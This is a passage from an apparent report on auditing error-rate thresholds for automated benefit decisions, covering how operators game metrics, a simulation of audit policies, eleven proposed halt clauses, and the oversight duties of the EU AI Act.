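Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied how gaming of the six-hour target varied over time at four hospitals. In *Games People Play*, a commentary on that study, Lines (2020) singles out its test of last digits. Among visits with a recorded length of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should be exactly 360 minutes, the longest stay that met the target. After the target began, the share ranged from 11% to 38%.

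Lines takes a higher percentage to mean more gaming. Rounding is again a possible explanation, since people who enter times by hand like round numbers such as six hours. But rounding alone should have produced much the same pattern before 2009. An auditor can also compare 360 minutes with 300 minutes, where staff had the same reason to round but nothing to gain from it.

For an error rate, the auditor should apply this test to whatever decides whether a case counts. Under the benefits agency's 14-day rule, that is the number of days staff take to correct an error. If they correct 40 errors on day 14 and only one on day 15, they may be working to the deadline, which is good for the claimants, or they may be marking errors as corrected before the agency has paid. The auditor could tell which from the payment dates. The weekly error rates are less useful, because there are only 52 a year and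 a cluster at 1.9% could easily be chance.

### Complaints, appeals and rulings

The auditor's last check uses cases that someone outside the agency has judged. Suppose an appeal tribunal later overturns 30 of the decisions from the reported week, and only 19 of them are among the 189 errors the agency counted. So the agency counted 63% of the errors the tribunal found. If it counted the same share of all its errors, the true total is 189 divided by 0.63, or about 300.

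The estimate is rough because there are only thirty cases. The 95% range runs from about 235 to 410 errors, but even the low end is above the 200 that the limit allows. The method requires a way to match the tribunal's cases with the agency's, but no new reviews.

The estimate is probably too low, because an agency is more likely to notice an error when the claimant disputes it. But if the agency's definition of an error excludes decisions the tribunal overturned because of new evidence, the auditor has to remove those cases first.

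Complaints are weaker evidence, since people also complain about correct decisions, but they arrive sooner. If complaints from self-employed claimants rose suddenly, the auditor would know to sample those claims. Court rulings usually arrive last, but one ruling can establish that a whole class of decisions was wrong. Legal advice did the same for Robodebt's income averaging, after years of argument over individual cases.

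### A simulation of repeated audits

Most operators report repeatedly, so they can learn how the auditor works and adjust their reports. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this. An operator reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of the half-yearly reports that European law requires from very large online platforms. The true figure changes slightly at random between rounds. A higher figure is better, as with the share of correct decisions, so a dishonest operator overstates it.

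In each round the operator also chooses whether to base its report on 1,000 cases or 100. When the auditor checks a round, it compares the reported figure *r* with the true one and objects if they differ by more than the usual 95% margin, 1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*), where *n* is the number of cases in the report. At a reported 50%, the auditor accepts a gap of up to 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and up to 9.8 points with 100, so it catches a five-point misstatement only in the larger report.

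Burnat and Davidson tested five ways of misreporting:

- Delay: the operator reports the true figure from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: it adds five points to the true figure in every round.
- Cherry-picking: it makes five estimates, each slightly off at random, and reports the highest.
- Attrition: when the true figure falls below 40%, it reports on only 100 cases and adds five points.
- Drift between audits: it reports honestly in the rounds that it knows the auditor will check and adds five points in the others.

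They ran these against five audit policies. Under the first, the auditor checked only the sixth round, and under the second, every third round. Under the third, the auditor checked four rounds chosen at random, though in the main experiment the operator knew which ones. Under the fourth, the minimum sample, the auditor checked every third round and also objected to any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, escalation, the auditor planned to check only the fifth and ninth rounds, but checked every later round after finding a gap of more than four points.

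The table gives the average number of rounds before the round in which the auditor caught the operator. Each combination had 30 runs, and a run in which the auditor caught nothing counts as 12.

| Behaviour | One check | Every third round | Four random rounds, disclosed | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
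| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Drift between audits | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

(The row for attrition comes from runs in which the true figure started at 30%, so that the operator had a reason to cut its sample. The others started at 50%.)

The minimum sample caught attrition at the first audit, but escalation never caught it. The auditor saw the five-point gap in the fifth round, became suspicious and checked every round from then on. It still accepted every report, because each rested on only 100 cases, which was too little evidence to reject it.

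The benefits agency can have the same problem. If its reported 1.8% were based on only 100 cases, the rule would allow a gap of 2.6 points, so a true rate of 3% could go undetected.

Attrition also changes who is affected. Burnat and Davidson multiplied each misstatement by the number of people it concerned, scoring people the report covered separately from those it left out. With checks every third round, drift scored 400 for covered people in the unaudited rounds and 0 for excluded people. Attrition scored 39 for covered people and 534 for excluded people. They warn against adding the two scores or reading them as measures of harm, but an auditor who looked only at people in the report would think attrition was the smaller problem.

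A minimum sample also flags honest operators with few cases. A small agency that decides 300 claims in a round could never meet a minimum of 500, so it would need a longer reporting period or some other exception.

### Keeping the schedule private

No policy caught the operator that misreported only between audits, because the operator knew which rounds the auditor would check. Burnat and Davidson therefore repeated the test of four random rounds without telling the operator which ones they were. They tried one operator that added five points every time and another that guessed which rounds the auditor would check and reported honestly in those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

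A simple calculation gives almost the same result. If the operator also picks four rounds out of 12, it escapes only if they are the same four the auditor picked, a 1 in 495 chance. An auditor can therefore announce how often it will check, so that results are comparable over time, and keep the dates secret.

Honest operators can also fail these checks by chance. When Burnat and Davidson simulated honest reports with ordinary sampling noise, each check raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. Over four checks, between 16.5% and 19.5% of honest operators had at least one. A stricter standard for each check brought this down to 6.5% or less, but with checks every third round it delayed the detection of cherry-picking from 2.7 rounds to 4.2. (The sequential tests described earlier are another way to handle repeated checks.)

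All the data in the benchmark are artificial. The auditor knows the true figure exactly, whereas a real auditor would have to estimate it by reviewing cases. Nobody in the simulation gains from misreporting or is penalised for it, and the operators don't change their behaviour after the auditor catches them, so the results cannot show which strategy a real company would choose. They also don't indicate how common gaming is.

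Burnat and Davidson also chose the five-point misstatement because it lies between the two margins, 3.1 and 9.8. Even the larger sample would have missed a two-point misstatement, and even the smaller one would have caught a ten-point misstatement. The benchmark is useful for comparing the weaknesses of audit rules, but an auditor has to put in realistic numbers before relying on it.

### What access the auditor needs

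Each step requires different information, and an outsider who can't get it can sometimes do a weaker version:

| Step | What the auditor needs | What an outsider can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the rate | One row per case, with every change of status | Calculate the highest and lowest rates that the published totals allow |
| Reconcile the figures | The wording and date of every rule change | Compare old and new versions of the published definition, and look for jumps in the rate between them |
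| Judge cases again | Complete case files, and the right to choose the sample | Ask people to share their own files, or submit test cases |
| Look for bunching | The time or amount in each case, without names | Use published distributions, if they are detailed enough |
| Compare with appeals | Case numbers that link rulings to the error count | Read published rulings and ask the operator how it counted those cases |

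The weaker versions can disprove a claimed error rate more easily than establish the true one. If 50 claimants share files that show clear errors and the agency counted none of those errors, its count is wrong. But those 50 volunteered, perhaps because they were angry, so their files don't show how common such errors are. Test cases work well for a public chatbot, where anyone can type in a question, but submitting false benefit claims without the agency's permission would probably be a crime.

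Operators can also reduce the access outsiders already have. Burnat and Davidson cite their earlier study of restrictions that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta placed on automated access to their data. These restrictions left "audit blind-spots" for anyone trying to verify the platforms' reports.

Privacy is a legitimate reason to withhold case files, especially when they contain medical or financial details. But reviewers can recompute the rate and look for bunching without names, and they can often read the files at the operator's office without taking copies. Cryptographic methods also let several parties calculate a figure together without showing each other their data. Burnat and Davidson describe one that researchers have used to monitor hiring software for fairness. It protects applicants' privacy, but it assumes that everyone follows the procedure honestly, so it would not stop an operator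 from entering a false record.

An auditor who can negotiate for only one thing should probably ask for the right to choose which cases to review. An operator that selects the files can hand over 5,000 and still leave out every disputed claim.

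## Writing a threshold that is harder to game

The benefits agency originally promised to halt the system if the error rate over the last four weeks exceeded 2%. Most of the manoeuvres described so far exploit something this promise leaves unspecified. The version below replaces it with eleven clauses. The numbers suit this agency and would need changing for another. Every clause also has a drawback, usually more work for reviewers or extra halts.

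### Definitions and records

> *Clause 1.* An error is a decision that the law did not support on the evidence in the file, or that the agency made without asking for evidence it needed. Correcting an error later does not remove it from the count. This definition dates from 5 January 2026. The agency logs every proposed change to it with a date, a reason and a name, and reports errors under both the old and new definitions for 13 weeks. The old definition applies to the limits until the auditor approves the new one.

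This blocks both the 14-day correction rule and the "incomplete information" label. Either one would have kept the agency out of breach in the faulty weeks.

It can also preserve a bad definition. Clause 1 doesn't count a correct decision as an error if it arrives two months late, though the claimant may lose their home because of the delay. The agency could let additions to the definition take effect at once and make only removals wait. But if 100 decisions a week are normally late, counting them doubles the normal error rate to 2%, and the agency can reasonably ask for a limit of 4%. It could then eliminate the delays and make 400 wrong decisions a week without exceeding the limit, twice as many as before. The auditor can prevent this by setting a separate limit for late decisions.

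> *Clause 2.* Every week the agency publishes, for each group of claimants, how many decisions the system made, how many claims are pending, how many decisions reviewers checked and how many errors they found. It lists renewals separately, and updates the figures for earlier weeks when it learns of more errors.

With these counts, anyone can calculate the error rate using the denominator they think is right, so padding the total or leaving claims marked "pending" achieves little.

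The drawback is that small numbers mislead people. If reviewers check 20 decisions from a group whose true error rate is 1%, they have an 18% chance of finding at least one error, which looks like a rate of 5% or more. Among 20 such groups, three or four will look that bad in an ordinary week, and a journalist may well write about the worst. This is a reason to print "1 of 20" rather than "5%". Very small groups also raise a privacy problem, because neighbours may be able to work out whose decisions were wrong. The agency can merge those groups in the published figures and show the auditor the full ones.

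### Checking enough cases

> *Clause 3.* Each week, reviewers from outside the team that runs the system check at least 20 randomly chosen decisions from each of 20 groups, which the agency names in advance. They decide each claim without seeing the system's answer. If a group has fewer than 20 decisions that week, they check all of them.

The fixed minimum keeps the agency from shrinking its sample, as one operator did in the simulated audits. It comes to 400 reviews a week. At half an hour each, they take 200 hours, which requires five to six full-time reviewers, or twice as many if two people judge every claim. Since large and small groups contribute equally to the sample, the agency has to weight each group by its size when it estimates the overall rate.

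A group with only five claims a week can't supply 20 in a week, and that shouldn't count as a violation. The agency should report such a group as "too few to judge yet" and add up its results over a longer period. Merging it with a larger group could hide a complete failure in the smaller one.

> *Clause 4.* An outside auditor repeats the reviewers' work for four randomly chosen weeks each year. The agency learns which weeks only afterwards.

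An operator that knows the dates of the checks can behave well on those dates, as the simulations showed, so Clause 4 keeps them secret. Operators also have a fair claim to know the rules they must follow, so the definition, the limits and the number of checks are all public. The agency has to keep every week's files ready for inspection, which is inconvenient but hardly unfair.

Secret metrics are harder to defend. Gasser and colleagues suggest that a regulator overseeing a credit-scoring model might look for stand-ins, such as postcodes or shopping habits, that let the model get around a fairness audit. If the regulator announced which stand-ins it was looking for, a lender could remove those and leave others. But a lender forced to shut down its model over a limit it was never told about could fairly complain. A sensible compromise is to use secret tests to decide when to investigate,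 and to order a shutdown only when a model exceeds a published limit.

### When to stop

> *Clause 5.* The system stops deciding a group's claims once the reviews give strong evidence that the group's error rate is above 5%.

The system could meet the overall limit and still get every claim from a small group wrong. Clause 5 rules this out for the 20 named groups, but not for any other group.

Watching 20 groups creates many chances of a false alarm. If each group's test has a 5% chance of one and the groups are independent, the chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is

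1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The simplest correction, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. With 20 groups, each test then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm falls to 4.9% if the groups are independent, and cannot exceed 5% even if they are not.

The price is delay. In the betting test described earlier, with the limit now at 5%, each error could multiply the money by 1.95 and each correct decision could multiply it by 0.95. A 5% chance of a false alarm means waiting until one unit has become 20, and a 0.25% chance means waiting for 400. Since 400 is 20 times 20, the correction doubles the wait:

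| Group's true error rate | Reviews needed without the correction | Reviews needed with it | Wait at 20 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | About 30 | About 60 | 1.5 weeks becomes 3 |
| 10% | About 145 | About 291 | 7 weeks becomes 15 |

As before, this assumes that the betting starts when the fault does. The group with five claims a week would need 12 weeks to supply 60 reviews, even if reviewers checked every claim.

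The agency can get much of this time back by responding in two stages. When a group's money reaches 20, reviewers start checking 100 of its claims a week instead of 20, but the system doesn't stop deciding the group's claims until the money reaches 400. For self-employed claimants, the rise from 20 to 400 then takes less than two working days instead of a week and a half. Each false alarm at 20 adds 40 hours of reviewing a week until it ends, but doesn't make anyone wait for a decision.

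The 64% applies to groups that sit exactly at the 5% limit. Groups at their normal 1% would almost never set off this test, because the limit is far above their rate. A high limit is therefore another way to avoid false alarms, but then a group can stay at 4% for years.

> *Clause 6.* A severe error is one that wrongly withholds $500 or more. If reviewers find three severe errors in a week, the system stops deciding claims for the groups in which those errors occurred.

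This prevents anyone from meeting the threshold by fixing routine, low-cost errors while leaving costly ones in place. The fault withholds $600 from a fifth of self-employed claimants, so 20 reviews would find about four such errors, with a 79% chance of finding at least three in the first week.

A single severe error would be too strict a trigger. If even one claim in 2,000 normally went that badly wrong, a trigger of one error would stop part of a healthy system about nine times a year, while a trigger of three would do so about once in 17 years. The drawback of clause 6 is that it invites an argument over every error near $500. An operator has an obvious motive to estimate such a loss at $490, so the outside auditor should recheck the amounts.

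> *Clause 7.* The whole system stops if reviewers find more than eight errors among the 80 decisions they check in a day, or if the estimated error rate over four weeks exceeds 2%.

The one-day rule is for sudden failures. If the system started getting a fifth of all decisions wrong, it would probably be stopped the same day. The four-week rule catches smaller faults that affect everyone. Because clause 7 fixes both periods, the agency can't switch to a 12-week average when it needs one. But the one-day rule requires reviewers to finish the same day, which leaves no time for a second opinion, and one corrupted batch of data could halt the system for everybody.

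For the example's fault, the rules would act at quite different times:

| Rule | When the fault would probably set it off |
|---|---|
| Three severe errors in a week | In the first week |
| 5% limit for self-employed claimants, with extra reviews | Before the end of the second week |
| 2% over four weeks | After the third week |
| More than eight errors in a day | Never |

### Who stops the system, and how it starts again

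> *Clause 8.* The agency's head of internal audit, or a named deputy, receives the figures at the same time as the managers and can halt all or part of the system. Neither has any responsibility for running it.

At JPMorgan, the people notified of a breach also approved the higher limit. Clause 8 gives the decision to someone who gains nothing from keeping the system on. That person will know less about the system, and will sometimes halt it over a problem that its engineers could have explained quickly. An internal auditor still works for the agency, so the board should have to explain publicly if it dismisses one.

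> *Clause 9.* After a breach, staff take over the affected claims at once. The agency then has five working days to show that the figure is wrong. If it cannot, the system stays off for those claims. Nobody may change a definition or a limit during those days.

This clause prevents both the four-week review and the temporary increase in the limit. It is probably the most expensive clause, because the agency needs staff who can do the system's work. If a claim takes an hour by hand, 1,000 self-employed claims a week would occupy about 27 full-time staff. Stopping the whole system would take about 270. No agency is likely to keep that many in reserve, so people would have to wait during a full halt. Five days will sometimes be too short to trace a mistake in the figures, and the agency will then halt a system that is working properly.

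> *Clause 10.* The system may resume deciding a group's claims once the agency has documented the cause and reviewers have found at most two errors in 124 trial decisions by the repaired system. The faulty weeks stay in the published record. Reviewers judge the restarted system from its first day. After a second halt for the same group within a year, the system may restart only with the auditor's consent.

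If the repair had failed and the group's error rate were still 5%, the system would pass the trial only one time in 20, and at 21% it would almost never pass. Requiring no errors in 60 trial decisions would be just as strict with a bad system, but would reject a properly repaired one 45% of the time. Allowing two errors in 124 decisions reduces that to 13%, but takes 32 more hours of reviewing. Counting errors from the first day avoids a four-week period after a restart when a high error rate could go undetected, and requiring consent stops the agency from alternating between short halts and long faulty runs.

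> *Clause 11.* No one loses pay, promotion or budget for ordering a halt in good faith, even if the system turns out to be healthy. The agency publishes every halt and its reason, but does not count halts as errors.

Without this clause, staff would have a reason to hesitate, the same one that worried the nuclear industry. But the clause will also lead some people to halt too easily, because halting has no consequences for them, and "good faith" is vague enough to dispute. Publishing the reasons for each halt should discourage careless ones, since few managers want to explain a repeated mistake.

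An operator without the resources to adopt every clause should start with clauses 1, 2 and 11, which need hardly any staff. Next it could adopt the part of clause 9 that forbids changing the rules during a breach, since this has no effect unless a breach occurs.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires parts of this specification for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that decide eligibility for public benefits. It gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. An agency that built its own system could have both sets of duties.

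Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a system is. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, treats some of the resulting duties as yes-or-no questions: whether the error rates are documented, and whether an alert goes out when performance drops. Assessors must judge case by case whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's purpose. So if an agency declared 98% accuracy, an auditor would still have to ask what it counted as an error.

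Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate" (current wording reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A system that no longer reaches its declared accuracy arguably breaks those rules. But the provider chose what to declare, and it can cite the words "as appropriate" to argue for a repair instead of a halt.

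Article 26 contains the clearest duty to halt, which falls on deployers. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This supports clause 8, but Article 26 doesn't require those people to be outside the operating team. The duty to suspend sets no numerical threshold, so an agency with a 1.9% error rate could have to suspend its system even if its own limit is 2%.

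Two other provisions are useful to an auditor. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to list the groups it is likely to affect. That list is a natural starting point for the 20 groups in clause 3. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is short for an audit. The federal auditors who criticised the SNAP reviews did not publish their findings on 2012 cases until 2015, so a specification should require the agency to keep its logs for several years, as far as data protection law allows.

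Article 72 requires providers to monitor systems after release by collecting and analysing performance data "actively and systematically" throughout each system's lifetime (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*). One purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to let providers take corrective action in time. The Act originally empowered the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans. In July 2026, Parliament and the member states replaced that power with guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more room to fit the plan to their own organisation, but also to choose convenient measures.

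Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents the reports as an early warning of harmful patterns. Reporting will probably work better for dramatic failures than for 200 small underpayments a week, because each underpayment might not look serious by itself.

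Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 15, 20, 26 and 27 because standards and national authorities were running late:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, which still covers Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 15, 20, 26 and 27 start for listed uses such as public benefits |
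| 2 August 2028 | The same articles start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. If the benefits agency's system is already running, it may have nearly four more years to comply. Exempting existing systems also gives their operators a reason to avoid a redesign, even one that would fix a fault.

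The new regulation contains a way to make a declared threshold binding. When the Commission's AI Office investigates a provider, the provider can offer commitments, such as a halt rule like the agency's, and the Office can make them compulsory. Breaking the rule could then cost the provider up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the breach continued, and the Office could reopen the case if the provider had supplied misleading information. However, the Office's powers cover only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms.

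### Guidance and proposals

Official guidance mostly tells operators to measure errors but lets them define what counts as one. In Australia, where the government ran Robodebt, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* now requires government agencies to monitor error rates, track performance against metrics they have defined in advance, and make sure the system's operators know when, why and how to intervene. It also suggests checking for recurring harms and for groups of people who are missing from the data. Those checks would have helped with Robodebt, but the statement sets no limit on errors and no rule for halting the system, so an agency could satisfy it with a threshold of 20%.

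Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the US agency NIST that found that even the vocabulary for monitoring AI after release is at an early stage. They also point to Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI in medical devices, under which a company sets out in advance how it will modify a device and validate each change. Clause 1 applies the same idea to measuring errors.

Many operators may not yet have a threshold to game. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, sorted the ways in which AI systems fall short of the Act. In one type of gap, a team measures accuracy but never sets an acceptable level, or says only that the system is "better than baseline". In another, a team tests carefully before release but monitors nothing afterwards. They developed a tool to find such gaps and tried it on questionnaires about nine systems, seven of which had gaps in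 more than one area. Nine systems are too few to show how common these gaps are, but an auditor should check that a threshold exists before asking whether anyone is gaming it.

Other researchers have proposed stricter rules, but none is binding. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would score each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system may run only if every score reaches its threshold, so a high score for auditability can't make up for a low one for human control. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each confidence interval must also reach the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the operator. Each decision rule has a version number, so nobody can quietly change it later.

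Saparning argues that requiring evidence for each score prevents gaming, but does not test this. The proposal also shows how easily a definition can go wrong, because it defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, then approves systems whose scores are high enough. Read literally, that rule favours dangerous systems, so anyone applying it would have to reverse the scale.

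Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, applies a similar rule to chatbots. AI models acting as judges score each answer on criteria such as data protection, and a chatbot that falls below the minimum on any one criterion is taken out of use, whatever its average. When the judges disagree, a person decides, though Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement is a good signal for calling one in. In a trial on 49 examples, four small models agreed with the human-written answers only 52% to 69% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Setting a separate minimum for each criterion is still a good idea, but these judges are too unreliable to be used to take a chatbot out of use.

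### Thresholds or judgement

Gasser and colleagues doubt that a refined metric will work for long, because they expect Goodhart's law to apply to it too. They would still measure, but with several measures that constrain each other. A hiring system, for example, could have separate measures for accuracy, equal selection rates between groups and stability across different data. For a platform that judges itself by user engagement, they would also have engineers, independent researchers and affected users meet regularly to discuss who is being harmed and what would count as failure.

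At the benefits agency, for example, clause 5 would miss a fault that affected foster parents if nobody had named them as a group. A panel that included a welfare adviser might hear about it within days.

But judgement is even easier to manipulate than a number. Saparning makes a similar point about NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which sets no thresholds. An organisation can follow all of it and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. The older cases are better evidence, since JPMorgan's managers used their judgement to raise limits and the SNAP committees used theirs to shrink errors. Insiders did the judging in both cases, so neither fairly tested an independent panel. But even an independent panel has to decide when its concerns are serious enough to stop a system, and if nobody has written down a limit beforehand, the operator can keep delaying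 that decision by asking for another meeting.

The agency can use both a fixed threshold and judgement if judgement can only be used to halt the system. The panel may ask the head of internal audit to halt it at an error rate of 1.2% because of what claimants report, but nobody may keep it running at 2.1% because they doubt the figure. This will cause some needless halts, which clause 9 limits by giving the agency five days to prove the figure wrong.

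Several measures help only if each has its own limit. Otherwise, after a bad week, managers can give the most weight to whichever measure looks best. Each extra limit also adds another chance of a false alarm and needs the same correction as the 20 groups. A few well-chosen measures are therefore better than a long list.

Gasser and colleagues also recommend that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone independent confirms that it still works. This would deal with the bad definition that clause 1 might preserve. But if only the limit lapsed after two years, the system would keep running without one, and the agency would gain by letting the review run late. If permission to run the system lapsed instead, the agency would have a reason to finish the review on time. A system that works well might then have to stop because the reviewers were busy, so the review should start several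 months before the deadline.
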